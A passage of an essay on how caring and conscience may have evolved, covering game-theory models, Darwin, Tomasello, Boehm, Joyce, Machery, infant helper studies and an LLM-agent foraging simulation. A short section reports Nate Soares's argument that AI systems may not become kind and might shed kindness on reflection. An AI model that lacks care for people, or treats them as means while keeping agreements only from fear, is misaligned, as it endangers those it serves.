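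Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose an altruistic parent who notices a need acts on it 95 per cent of the time. Suppose a hedonistic parent who notices the same need feels distress in 95 per cent of cases, sees helping as the best relief in 95 per cent of those, and then acts as dependably as the altruist. The hedonist helps only 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If the two motives failed independently, a parent with both would neglect the child in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Sober and Wilson concluded that selection had probably produced parents with both.

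Stich, in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, finds none of their arguments convincing, though he thinks the most powerful one raises deep questions about how human motivation is organised. The reliability argument depends on such questions because it assumes that the hedonist's extra links are weak, and selection could have strengthened them. A parent might always feel distress when its child cries, and might be born with a belief, which no experience could change, that only helping will end that distress. Each 95 per cent figure would then be close to 100, and the hedonist would be about as dependable as the altruist. The figure for the parent with both motives is also too favourable, because a single lapse of attention or bout of exhaustion can defeat both.

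Reliability therefore favours a direct desire only if evolution could produce one more easily than a hedonist with such secure links. Nobody has shown which was easier to produce. Sober and Wilson have a good case that selection could have produced caring and that caring was no worse than hedonism, but a weaker case that it was better.

*Review of Unto Others* raises a different objection, that parental care seems the least peculiar kind of human caring and the easiest to explain. A parent and child share so much genetic interest that wanting what is good for the child seldom works against the parent's own interests. An unrelated partner's interests can differ sharply from the helper's, and a faker has most to gain when they do.

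### Feelings as commitments

The economist Robert Frank took up the harder case in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Suppose two people could profit by starting a business together, but each would have chances to cheat undetected. If both care only about their own gain, each expects the other to cheat, and they never start. Promises don't help, because a calculating person would break a promise whenever doing so was profitable. But if both would feel too guilty to cheat, and each could tell this about the other, they could start the business and both profit.

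According to Frank, honest people still lose out each time they pass up a chance to cheat. They benefit earlier, when others trust them enough to deal with them. A feeling can secure that trust because the person who has it cannot switch it off once the deal is done.

The same reasoning explains less attractive emotions. If a thief knows that a man would be angry enough to spend $300 recovering a $200 briefcase, the thief will probably steal from someone else. So Frank's argument predicts feelings that bind the people who have them to a course of action, and concern for others is only one of them.

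A faker who could show guilt and affection without feeling them would do better than anyone. Frank answers that people cannot fully control the signs of emotion. Few can blush at will, and some of the facial muscles that move in grief are hard to move deliberately. Others can therefore detect many fakers with effort.

Frank used a simple model to show what follows. It can be run with the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which two helpers gain 2 each, a helper who meets a cheat loses 1, and the cheat gains 3. Suppose that a helper can spend 0.3 units on checking potential partners and be sure of finding a genuine one. Checking then brings 1.7. A helper who doesn't check averages 2h − (1 − h), or 3h − 1, where h is the fraction of the population that is genuine. Checking is worthwhile when

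2 − 0.3 > 3h − 1

which means when h is below 0.9. Below that level helpers check, and the fakers, who can find only one another, get nothing. Above it helpers stop bothering and fakers flourish. The population settles at about 90 per cent genuine helpers and 10 per cent fakers. In general, the fakers' share is the cost of checking divided by the benefit of receiving help.

So genuine concern survives in this model, but fakers do too. Fakers would disappear if checking took no effort and take over if it were impossible, so the result depends on whether feelings show. In later experiments, Frank and two colleagues let strangers talk for about half an hour and then play a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and the players predicted better than chance who would cheat. This supports the claim that people can judge trustworthiness from a short meeting, but it doesn't establish that they were detecting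 concern rather than, say, a habit of following rules.

Frank also had to explain how the signals started. Blushing could not have spread because it signaled honesty until others already read it that way. He suggested that such signs began as by-products of bodily changes that served other purposes. If so, the commitment route depends on a species' anatomy. It might be available to animals with expressive faces and voices, while equally clever animals with rigid faces might need some other sign.

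He described another advantage of feelings that does not depend on others detecting them. The gain from cheating usually comes at once and the damage to reputation comes later, so an impatient animal will cheat even when cheating leaves it worse off overall. Guilt is unpleasant immediately, which offsets the temptation. Caring therefore works better than calculating for animals that misjudge future consequences, as humans often do.

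### Competition to be chosen

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber gave less weight to leaking emotions and more to a person's record. In *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013) they argued that human ancestors depended on joint work such as hunting and could choose whom to work with. Suppose two equally good hunters bring home ten portions of meat. If one keeps seven, the other can leave and find a partner who will share equally. A hunter who always accepts three portions also loses out, because another partner would give five. Selection should therefore favour people who offer and expect shares close to what each could get elsewhere, which for equal partners means equal shares.

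This explains why people would want to look fair. Baumard and his colleagues argued that the easiest way to look fair over the long run is to be fair. Others can learn about a person's conduct in many ways, and a cheat must judge each time whether anyone will find out.

The repeated game from the account of reciprocity shows how accurate that judgement must be. With a 0.9 chance of another round after each round, a good partnership is worth an average of 18 units beyond the current one. Refusing to help saves 1 unit now. If being caught would end the partnership, a calculating helper gains by cheating only when the chance of discovery is below 1 in 18. If it would also lose another partnership of the same value through gossip, the chance must be below 1 in 36. An animal that often misjudges who is watching would do better never to cheat.

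But a calculator could draw the same conclusion. Knowing that it makes mistakes, it could adopt a policy of never cheating a valued partner, and it would then behave the same way as someone sincerely fair. Partner choice explains why selection would favour dependable conduct and saving the effort of calculating each case, but not whether the motive is affection, attachment to a rule or habit. Baumard and his colleagues were mainly explaining fairness, and a trader can be scrupulously fair without caring about her customers.

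Friendship shows more directly how partner choice could favour caring. In 1996 the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides compared a person in trouble to someone asking a bank for a loan. Banks prefer to lend to people who can repay, and those who need money most are often the worst risks. A calculating ally has the same reason to withdraw when a companion falls seriously ill. We would therefore expect people to look for friends who value them in particular and will stay when repayment is unlikely. The first serious illness exposes friends who were only pretending to care. If people can recognise real friends, even imperfectly, those who care will attract more friends than those who merely trade fairly.

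### How empathy might work

Even if selection favours caring, a brain needs some way to make another's welfare matter to it. One proposal is that people understand others by using the same mental systems they use for themselves. On this view, someone who sees a neighbour shut a finger in a door uses the systems that would handle their own injury to predict that the neighbour will shout and pull the hand away. Because those systems also produce pain, the observer may feel a little of it too.

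Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, distinguishes empathy from sympathy in *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He uses "empathy" for predicting another brain by putting one's own similar brain into a similar state, which is the practical method because a brain is too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch. "Sympathy" is the further step of being pleased by another's pleasure and hurt by another's pain. Many writers use "empathy" for both, but the difference is important because a con artist also needs to predict what a victim will feel.

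Yudkowsky suggests that sympathy began with relatives. When humans were evolving, what a child or sibling wanted usually had something to do with its reproductive success. A parent who winces when a child winces will therefore help in many situations without needing a separate instinct for each. Selection might instead have produced an abstract desire for relatives to get what they want, but the brain would then have needed some way to represent wanting. Sharing relatives' feelings was a smaller change if brains could already mirror others.

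He extends this argument to allies. Vampire bats share blood with companions that have fed them, and a specific urge to share food could explain that. A person who feels bad when friends feel bad has a more general motive, which leads to many kinds of favour and discourages many kinds of offence. Such a motive would be valuable in a species where the most formidable individual is often the one with the most friends.

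Yudkowsky cites mirror neurons as evidence for the machinery. These brain cells are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and researchers have recorded them directly in primates. But responding to a raised finger is different from sharing grief, and a link between matching actions and caring needs separate evidence.

Shared feeling does not always lead to help, either. Piccinini and Schulz cite Olga Klimecki's finding that empathy predicts altruistic behaviour when it takes the form of compassion, but not distress. Someone overwhelmed by a patient's pain may leave the room, as Sober and Wilson's hedonistic parent might. The strength of empathy also varies with whether the other person belongs to the group and has behaved fairly.

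Sympathetic people have long been suspected of helping only to relieve their own discomfort. Piccinini and Schulz reply that a person can feel better after helping without having helped for that reason. They are right when sympathy produces a desire for the other's good. But the suspicion is correct if sympathy produces only a desire for the unpleasant feeling to stop, and the person will then help only when leaving is harder than helping.

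Yudkowsky thinks that mirroring, having evolved once, could evolve again in an alien species, and that a significant fraction of intelligent species might have sympathy. But he stresses that empathy is only one way to predict a mind. A creature that could build a separate model of another mind, as an engineer models a bridge, would not have to feel anything. It might keep treaties for fear of reprisal and still regard everyone, including its own kind, as a means to an end.

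### Other ways to get the same result

In 2022 Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that human kindness owes much more to accident than these accounts suggest. He was answering the hope that AI systems would become kind if they learned among other agents, but three of his claims apply to evolved minds as well. (He also claimed that a mind might discard its kindness on reflection, which matters most for concern beyond the group.)

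He first claims that other traits could have served the same purpose as kindness. If kindness spread because it made alliances easier, a long record of honesty might have worked too. So might a mind that others could read easily, since people who can see a partner's plans don't need the partner's affection. Two allies might even merge completely, so that neither had separate interests to pursue at the other's expense.

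These alternatives show that caring is not the only possible solution to the problem of trust, but evolution works by small changes to existing animals. Separate animals that each reproduce cannot easily merge, and a reputation for honesty with strangers needs observers who can compare and report. Mammals and birds were feeding their young long before they could exchange promises. If parental motives already included concern for the young, extending it to friends may have required less change than evolving a transparent mind. But this defence of caring depends on a species' history. An intelligent species descended from animals that released their eggs and swam away would have no parental motives to extend, and for that species Soares's alternatives look more competitive.

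His second claim is that even minds that solve the problem of trust by adopting some of each other's goals can vary in many details. They may differ in how much of those goals they adopt, how long they forgive, which kinds of cheating they notice, and whether they seek others' company or merely tolerate it. Humans also have particular weaknesses, such as a tendency to be corrupted by power. A different species might turn on its friends under conditions that no human would think to guard against. Soares concludes that a mind very unlike a human one, and different in these details, would probably not be kind in any sense humans would recognise.

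That conclusion depends on how narrowly we describe kindness, as it did for the lizards that live on twigs. An animal that forgives once instead of five times still cares about its friends if it wants their good for their sake. A species that gave its friends' interests almost no weight would hardly count as caring. So the argument gives us good reason to think human kindness is very unlikely to recur in its exact form, but much less reason to think moral concern in the broad sense is unlikely, because many combinations of these details would still qualify.

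Soares's third claim is that empathy may depend on quirks of the human brain. He finds it plausible that humans use the same machinery to model others as to model themselves, and that imagining another's pain hurts because both models share a format. In a mind with a different design, several unrelated parts might serve the functions that pain serves in humans, and nothing would link another's injury to its own. He offers this as an example of how much could depend on such details, and does not claim to know that empathy works this way.

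The claim is stronger for machines than for evolved animals. Soares notes that humans can use their own minds as a shortcut for predicting their companions because those companions are human too. An AI system trying to predict humans lacks this advantage, but the members of any evolved social species would have it, since they would also live among others built much like themselves. Even so, a different species might use this shortcut and keep its predictions separate from its feelings.

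Critics of Soares have replied that kindness cannot be so unnatural, since friendly behaviour appears repeatedly in nature. The mathematics of kin selection and reciprocity supports their point for helping, but it doesn't show how often caring evolves. Studies of how rats and apes respond to each other's distress are more relevant to that question.

Another reply is that genuine caring is hard to outcompete. Soares sets out this reply, though he rejects the view it supports. Humans are good at spotting people who want to make deals but don't care about their partners, and such people tend to do worse. No simple change to human psychology seems to make people much more successful at reproducing, and ruthless people have not replaced the rest. This fits Frank's model, which predicts a persistent minority of fakers. It is decent evidence that caring is stable in human societies now, but weaker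 evidence that caring was likely to arise, because a trait can be stable when common but unable to spread when rare, as with tit-for-tat.

### A simulation with language models

Models like Frank's reduce each individual to a fixed strategy. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, instead simulated a society of hunter-gatherers in which a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, made each character's decisions. The characters gathered plants, hunted animals that could injure them, sent messages, shared food, robbed, fought and had children. They lost health over time and died if it reached zero.

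Each run began with eight characters, two of each of four moral types. Universal characters cared about everyone. Reciprocal ones cared about those who showed similar concern. Kin-focused ones cared about their families and used everyone else as a means to an end. Selfish ones cared only about themselves and did not look after their children. The researchers assigned these types through written instructions, and children always inherited their parent's type.

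In the basic setting, food was plentiful, and characters could see each other's types and had two rounds of communication before each round of action. Three other settings each changed one of these conditions. For each type, the table shows the number of runs in which at least one character of that type was alive at step 80. Several types could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
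|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused characters benefited from universal characters' generosity and used the surplus for their own families. When food was scarce, reciprocal characters shared within coalitions and shut out those who did not contribute, while selfish characters sometimes attacked one another as competitors. When types were hidden, reciprocal characters mistook some cooperative neighbours for selfish ones and lost possible partners. Universal characters did not need to identify anyone before helping, and they survived in all four runs.

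Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that the best moral type depends on how hard it is to judge others. They count the setting with less communication as a success for universal characters, but reciprocal characters survived there in three of the four runs and universal ones in two, a difference that could easily be chance. Selfish characters also did not always do worst, since they survived as often as reciprocal ones in the basic setting and more often than kin-focused ones in two of the other settings.

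The comparison also leaves out the most relevant rival, a sensible calculator that would feed its children and pretend to care about its neighbours. The simulation's selfish characters neglected their own children, who started life with very little health and usually needed feeding. The kin-focused type came closest to the calculator, since it treated non-relatives as means, and it survived more often than any other type in the basic setting. When types were hidden, its helpfulness towards relatives looked like general cooperation until others had known it for longer.

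Even a larger simulation would be weak evidence about evolution in other species. The language models were trained on human writing, which is full of loyalty, suspicion, revenge and gratitude. A character told to be reciprocal behaves as human texts suggest a reciprocal person would, and its neighbours judge it in the same way. Zhou and colleagues repeated the basic setting with two other language models, and the kin-focused type again did best, but those models were trained on human writing too. The researchers also wrote the caring into the instructions from the start. At most, the simulation tests which motives last among characters who reason like people, and they present its results as hypotheses.

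## From caring to conscience and shared rules

An animal can care about its companions without having a conscience. A woman who visits her sick brother only because she loves him may stop without guilt if her love cools, whereas with a conscience she might keep visiting.

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce stresses the difference between caring about others and making moral judgements. Members of a species might love one another so much that they never wanted to do harm, and they could live in peace without ever thinking that harm was forbidden. In Joyce's view, moral judgement begins with the thought that an act is prohibited whether or not one wants to do it, and that anyone who does it deserves blame.

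Conscience applies this thought to oneself. *The Balanced View of the Value of Conscience* describes it as a feeling that usually comes unbidden, is hard to ignore, and is backed by the threat of guilt and shame. Many of the standards people judge themselves by are norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines as the rules of a group. An account of how conscience began therefore has to explain both why individuals feel bad when they break a rule and how a group comes to share rules.

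### Darwin's four steps

In 1869 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, publicly doubted that it could explain the human mind and morality. *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* (Hale, 2021) describes *The Descent of Man* as partly a reply to Wallace. Darwin traced morality to the social instincts, especially the affection between parents and young, whereas most earlier writers had traced it to self-interest. He therefore thought moral feeling was concerned with others from the start.

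The social instincts are the first of his four steps. They matter for conscience because they last. An animal that always lives in a group is ready at any moment to warn or defend its companions, while hunger, anger and fear come and go.

Darwin thought that a highly developed mind could not help going over its past actions. Suppose a hungry man steals food from a neighbour. Later he can barely recall how the hunger felt, but he still feels sympathy for the neighbour and wants the good opinion of his fellows. When he compares the faint memory of hunger with these lasting feelings, he feels the dissatisfaction that Darwin thought every animal feels when an instinct goes unsatisfied, and he resolves to act differently.

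Darwin used the swallow as an example. In late autumn a mother's urge to migrate sometimes overcomes her attachment to her young, and she flies south and leaves them to die. Once she arrives, the urge is gone. Darwin wrote that if she had a mind like a human's, she could not stop picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger, and she would feel agonies of remorse.

Language then lets members of a community say how they want each other to behave, and public opinion becomes the main guide to conduct. Darwin argued that public opinion has this power only because sympathy makes people care about praise and blame. Its influence explains why people feel remorse over acts that hurt nobody, such as refusing to fight a duel or eating unclean food. Darwin also repeated a magistrate's story about a man in Western Australia whose wife had died of disease. The man believed he owed it to her to kill a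 woman of a distant tribe. When the magistrate forbade it, the man grew thin and could not rest, and he recovered only after he had gone away and killed a woman.

The last step is habit. With practice, people obey their social feelings without a struggle, until a hungry man no longer thinks of stealing. Darwin thought that people might also inherit such habits from their parents, an idea biologists no longer accept, but habit can have this effect within one lifetime.

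Darwin's account is weakest where it claims that social feelings outlast their rivals. He admitted that the wish for another man's property is as persistent as any desire, but answered that owning the thing satisfies the thief less than he expected. That answer doesn't cover grudges. If a man hates an enemy for twenty years and then spares him out of brief pity, Darwin's mechanism predicts that he will feel remorse for sparing him.

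Regret is also different from guilt. Someone who stays at home and misses a good party may regret it for weeks without thinking he did anything wrong. The swallow's distress could be of this sort. Regret becomes guilt when one judges the act wrong by some standard, and in Darwin's account the standards come mostly from public opinion, at the third step. He seems to have accepted this, since he thought the word "ought" merely expressed awareness of a rule of conduct, whatever its origin.

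Darwin's claim that conscience was inevitable assumes that the animal lives in a group all the time. A species that gathered for only a few weeks a year to breed might have no lasting social feelings with which to judge its past acts. The claim also assumes that the animal has language, which Darwin counted among the intellectual powers. If language rarely evolves, even in clever animals, conscience by Darwin's route will be rare too.

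### Conscience as a side effect of intelligence

The biologist Francisco Ayala argues in *The Difference of Being Human* (2010) that a species needs only three abilities to make moral judgements, and that high intelligence supplies them all. The first is foreseeing the consequences of one's actions. Pulling a trigger, for example, is wicked only if the person knows that the bullet will hit someone. The second is making value judgements, which requires enough abstract thought to compare things and see one as better than another. The third is choosing between courses of action, which requires imagining more than one.

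Ayala thinks that intelligence evolved because it helped human ancestors make tools. Walking upright freed their hands, and those who could picture a knife or an arrow as a means to some end survived better. The same ability to connect means with ends later let them foresee how their actions would affect other people. In his account, moral judgement emerged as a by-product of intelligence, much as feathers seem to have evolved for warmth before birds used them to fly. He believes it emerged suddenly when intelligence crossed a threshold, just as water heats gradually but boils at a definite temperature, and that no other living species has crossed that threshold.

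He doubts that selection favoured moral judgement directly. He argues that how people act can affect how many offspring they leave, but that merely judging an act good or evil is unlikely to. He allows that once people could make moral judgements, the resulting cooperation may have benefited them, so moral judgement could have started as a by-product and later become an adaptation.

If Ayala is right, a species with human-level intelligence is almost certain to develop a conscience. Nearly all the uncertainty is then about whether such intelligence evolves, which in his account depended on upright walking and tools.

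But Ayala's three abilities don't seem to be enough. A burglar foresees that the owners will be out, values having their jewels, and chooses their house over the one next door. He can do all this without thinking that burglary is wrong. Ayala defines moral behaviour as taking one's effects on others into account "in a sympathetic way", yet sympathy is not one of his three conditions. He says that human empathy also comes from advanced intelligence. Intelligence can help a person understand that someone else is in pain, but a torturer can understand this without feeling sympathy. Ayala cites Darwin in support, but Darwin listed well-marked social instincts as a condition alongside intellect.

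The argument that judging doesn't affect fitness is also doubtful. A person who condemns a cheat may warn others and refuse to hunt with him, which affects both people's reproductive success. A person who condemns cheating in general may cheat less and attract better partners.

The main rival to Ayala's account is gene-culture coevolution. On this theory, early human groups differed in their customs, and customs of loyalty and fairness favoured people with genes for moral emotions. Those emotions made more demanding customs possible, and the cycle repeated. Ayala objects that this process should have produced much the same morality everywhere, whereas moral codes vary widely and change fast. The objection fails if humans evolved a readiness to learn whatever rules their group has. Ayala himself compares morality to language, where all humans share the capacity and each community has its own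 version.

*The Evolution of Moral Cognition* argues that moral intuitions come from specialised mental programs, not from general intelligence. Its reasoning is that no general-purpose mind could calculate which actions will leave the most descendants in the distant future, so selection must have produced different programs for different social situations. This is a good reason to expect specialised social instincts, but it does not refute Ayala, because a by-product does not have to increase the number of anyone's descendants.

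Morality could also be a by-product of emotion rather than intellect. In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz grounds moral norms in emotions. If people come to condemn stealing because others have taught them to feel angry or ashamed about it, they don't need a special moral faculty. But then an intelligent species without anger or shame might never condemn anything.

### What may have been special about human ancestors

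Other researchers think human ancestors acquired a conscience because of unusual circumstances in their history. The four best-known accounts concern different periods and explain different parts of conscience, so they could all be partly true.

In *Mothers and Others* (2009), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy estimates that raising a human child until it can feed itself takes roughly 13 million calories, far more than a foraging mother could find alone while caring for other children. Fathers, grandmothers, older siblings and neighbours had to help. Hrdy thinks this began almost two million years ago, before human ancestors had very large brains. A baby that depended on several people, any of whom might put it down and leave, did better if it could hold their attention and sense how they felt about it. Over many generations, selection favoured children who were good at understanding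 what others thought and felt, and who were eager for approval.

Hrdy's account explains why humans might care so much about what others think of them. Darwin's third step depends on this concern, but he mostly took it for granted. Her account does not explain rules, because a child can want to please its grandmother without thinking that displeasing her is wrong. Comparisons with other primates that share childcare can test the link between shared care and concern for others.

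In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes two steps by which rules might have begun. In the first, he suggests, human ancestors about 400,000 years ago could no longer get enough food alone and had to forage with partners. Someone who will need a partner again has reason to keep that partner alive and willing to cooperate. Partners also came to share standards for each job, such as driving an antelope or spearing it, and these applied to whoever did the job. Tomasello thinks that people learned to judge themselves by the standards they applied to their partners. Someone who abandoned a joint hunt could then see that the partner's protest was deserved.

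Tomasello's second step came with modern humans, perhaps 150,000 years ago, when competing groups had grown too large for everyone to know everyone else. People now had to cooperate with strangers from their own group, and they could because everyone followed the same customs. Standards that had held between two partners became rules for the whole group. Adults taught these rules to children as the right way to behave, and anyone could enforce them.

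His evidence comes largely from experiments with young children. Hamann, Warneken, Greenberg and Tomasello reported in 2011 that when two three-year-olds worked together to pull in rewards and one got three while the other got one, the lucky child often handed one over to make the shares equal. Children did this less when they had not worked together. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) had children of two and three watch a puppet play a simple game differently from the way an adult had shown them. Many objected, and the three-year-olds often told the puppet how one is supposed to play. These results fit Tomasello's idea that working together encourages fairness and that children quickly treat a practice as a rule. But the children were living today and had grown up among adults who share and correct each other, so the results can't date the two steps or show that foraging caused them.

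The anthropologist Christopher Boehm emphasised fear more. He studied reports of about fifty foraging societies that he thought resembled those of human ancestors, and found that their members generally refused to let anyone dominate them. People criticised a would-be bully, then mocked him, then avoided him. If he kept on, they might drive him out or kill him. Weapons made this much easier, because a weak man with a spear can kill a strong one, especially with friends to help. In *Moral Origins* (2012) Boehm argued that by about 250,000 years ago, when people hunted large animals and had to share the meat, groups were punishing bullies and thieves often enough to affect human evolution. Those who could foresee the group's anger and control themselves left more descendants.

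Boehm's account explains self-control well, but conscience requires more than fear of punishment. A thief who behaves only while others are watching knows what the group forbids but does not accept it. Boehm answered that people who absorbed the rules and felt ashamed at the thought of breaking them got into trouble less often than those who weighed the risk each time. Frank claimed the same advantage for guilt in impatient animals. Punishment can also produce conscience only in a species suited to it, since honeybees police one another and show no sign of shame.

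The philosopher Philip Kitcher starts from the limits of caring, in an account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in three stages. Early human ancestors lived in mixed groups, somewhat like those of chimpanzees, in which weaker members needed allies. They could not work out whom it would benefit them to support, so selection gave them a blind tendency to respond to the wishes of possible allies. The tendency was weak, and selfish drives often overrode it. Quarrels kept breaking out, and the group spent hours making peace, for example by grooming each other far more than cleanliness required. The time this took limited the size of the group and what its members could do together.

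Rules solved the problem because someone who did not feel like sharing could still follow a rule to share. Guilt and resentment strengthened the rules, and people who reliably obeyed them became attractive allies. Over thousands of years, cultures developed these simple rules into today's moral systems. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher calls ethics a social technology that people invented to make up for failures of altruism and have been modifying ever since.

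People in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica invented writing separately, because each had records to keep and the ability to devise signs. If ethics is also an invention, then clever animals who depend on each other and keep quarrelling might well invent rules too. Kitcher's account describes only one species in detail, but if it is right, morality could be fairly likely in others with the same problem.

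All four accounts are hard to test, because shame and promises leave no fossils. According to the encyclopedia, the evolution of caring poses a similar problem, because it is much easier to model how caring could have evolved than to show that it did evolve that way.

### Why judge, if you already care?

Joyce agrees with Kitcher that caring often fails, but he thinks selection acted on moral judgement itself. People know they should save food for winter or keep a useful promise, yet they still give in to temptation. A person who thinks "I would rather keep this promise" can easily be talked out of it, because a preference can change. One who thinks "I must keep it, and I would deserve contempt if I didn't" is less likely to bargain with herself. Joyce suggests that ancestors who thought this way helped more dependably and benefited from their partners' trust and their own good reputations.

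Joyce's hypothesis explains why moral rules seem to bind people regardless of what they want, which the by-product view leaves puzzling. Ayala's foresight and choice would equally produce advice, such as "steal only when nobody is looking". But strong habits or a fear of angry spirits could also have stopped people from bargaining with themselves. Joyce presents his view as plausible, not proven. He also uses it to question whether moral beliefs are justified, which is a separate matter.

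Joyce's account suggests that moral judgement might evolve in other species whose members can think about rules, depend on long-term cooperation and often give in to temptation, because it would help them resist. A species that was never tempted, because it always valued next year's food as much as today's, might keep its agreements without any sense of obligation.

### Norms everywhere, morality perhaps not

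Joyce and his opponents mostly assume that all human societies have morality. The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks that all societies have norms, but that morality, as a special kind of norm, is a historical invention.

The usual evidence against him comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues, who told children about a child who hits another and a child who leaves the classroom without permission. They asked how bad each act was, and whether it would be all right if no rule forbade it, or if it happened at home or in another school. Children as young as two and a half said that hitting was worse and was wrong everywhere, even without a rule, while leaving the room was wrong only where a rule forbade it. When asked why hitting was wrong, children mentioned harm or fairness. If children everywhere make this distinction so early, moral judgement looks like part of human nature.

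Machery (2012), in *Delineating the Moral Domain*, replies that the line looks sharp only because Turiel's team used a narrow range of acts. In a study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, poorer participants in Brazil and the United States judged that it was universally wrong for a family to eat their dog after a car had killed it, though the act involved no harm or unfairness. Participants in a study by Daniel Kelly and colleagues thought it was worse for an officer to give a drunken sailor five lashes in 2004 than three hundred years earlier, when whipping was common and legal, so they did not treat this harmful act as equally wrong at all times. When Paulo Sousa and colleagues repeated the work, about 15 to 20 per cent of participants said that acts such as whipping and torture were wrong only in some places or only without permission. Sousa's team noted that these people often mentioned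 the act's usefulness or the victim's consent, so they might not have been treating the rule as a convention. Machery answers that Turiel's theory predicts that people will condemn such acts regardless of their usefulness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* says that "the jury is still out" on whether Turiel's distinction holds across cultures. It describes two recent studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues, who asked people about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many called these acts harmless but judged them the way Turiel's children judged hitting. But Edward Royzman and colleagues found that people may see harm where researchers don't. In one story, a dinner guest spits in his own glass before drinking. When asked, 71 per cent of participants said that other guests were negatively affected. Royzman's team suggests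 that humans may have an inborn rule against harming people, which gives some of the norms they learn a special status.

Machery reports the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's finding that every language has words for "ought", "good" and "bad", but not every language has words for "right" and "wrong", and some have no word for "moral". A missing word doesn't prove that the idea is missing, since people can treat kinds of rule differently without naming them. In 2012 Machery left open whether the moral kind of rule was an adaptation or a cultural invention, but his 2018 essay *Morality: A Historical Invention* argues for invention. Machery and O'Neill (2018) also conclude in *The normative sense* that the distinction between moral and conventional norms is probably not universal. They think people everywhere may tend to experience norms as external to themselves and to make rules about certain subjects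 more than others.

Machery and Mallon (2010), in *Evolution of Morality*, distinguished three versions of the claim that morality evolved. They found decent evidence for the two weaker versions, one of which is that humans evolved a general capacity for norms, but none for the strongest, that humans evolved a specifically moral way of thinking.

If morality means a special class of rules about harm and fairness that hold everywhere, Machery gives reason to think that even some humans lack the idea, and other species could easily lack it too. But a conscience does not require that idea. A man who is ashamed both of eating forbidden food and of striking his mother has a conscience, even if he sees no difference in kind between them. Machery's evidence therefore barely changes how likely a species is to evolve a conscience.

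### What infants prefer

If selection built something moral into humans, traces of it might appear before parents have taught a child any rules. J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom looked for them in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Babies watched a wooden shape with large eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In some trials a second shape pushed it up from behind, and in others a third pushed it down. When an experimenter then offered the babies the helper and the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

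Hamlin and her colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations. When the shape on the hill had no eyes and did not move by itself, babies showed no preference between the shape that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down. In a further experiment, 7 out of 8 babies in each age group preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and 7 out of 8 preferred a neutral shape to the hinderer.

Damian Scarf and colleagues objected in 2012 that babies might simply have liked the way the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. In their version, babies chose whichever shape appeared with the bounce, even if it was the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version did not point up the hill, so babies may not have realised that it was trying to climb. In a 2018 meta-analysis of many such studies, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian estimated that about two thirds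 of infants chose the helpful character. That is well above half, though the original study found 26 out of 28.

ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, then did a much larger test, which Kelsey Lucca, Francis Yuen and their colleagues reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). The researchers registered their plan in advance. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and the analysis included 567 of them.

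| Study | What the infants saw | Infants in the analysis | Share who chose the shape that pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | A climber helped or hindered | 28 | 93% |
| ManyBabies | A climber helped or hindered | About 300 | 49.34% |
| ManyBabies | An object pushed up or down | About 265 | 55.85% |

Neither ManyBabies result differed reliably from 50 per cent, and the two did not differ reliably from each other. If two thirds of babies preferred helpers in this experiment, about 200 of the 300 should have chosen the helper. Only about 150 did, far too few for chance to explain.

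The result is strong evidence that this hill scene does not produce a large preference in infants of this age, but weaker evidence about infants in general. The babies watched the scene on a screen instead of live, which may have held their attention less well, and the analysis excluded more than 40 per cent of those tested. Other experiments, with puppets that open boxes or return balls, need separate replications. The preference might also appear later. Felix Warneken and Tomasello found in 2006 that 22 of 24 toddlers aged eighteen months helped an adult at least once, for example by picking up something he had dropped and was reaching for.

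A null result would not show that people learn morality from scratch, because traits that aren't learned can still appear after birth, as adult teeth do. If the 2007 result had held up, it would have shown only that babies like helpers. That preference would benefit any animal that has to choose companions, but it involves no judgement of the baby's own conduct, so babies could be born with it and still grow up without a conscience.

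Even if we proved that conscience is innate in humans, we would learn little about how likely it was to evolve. Humans are born with chins, for example, but no other living primate has one.

### A requirement, or only the human route?

Even if Hrdy, Tomasello, Boehm and Kitcher are all correct about what happened to human ancestors, another intelligent species might not need the same history to develop a conscience. Each circumstance in that history would have contributed something to conscience, but another way of life might contribute the same thing.

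| Circumstance in human history | What it may have contributed | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared childcare | Interest in others' feelings and approval | Adults who depend on each other for warmth or defence |
| Foraging with partners | Standards that apply to oneself and others alike | Building dams or nests together |
| Armed coalitions against bullies | Self-control and fear of the group's anger | Venom or horns that make every member dangerous |
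| Rules to repair failures of altruism | Agreement on what counts as wrong | Possibly nothing, if the agreement needs language |

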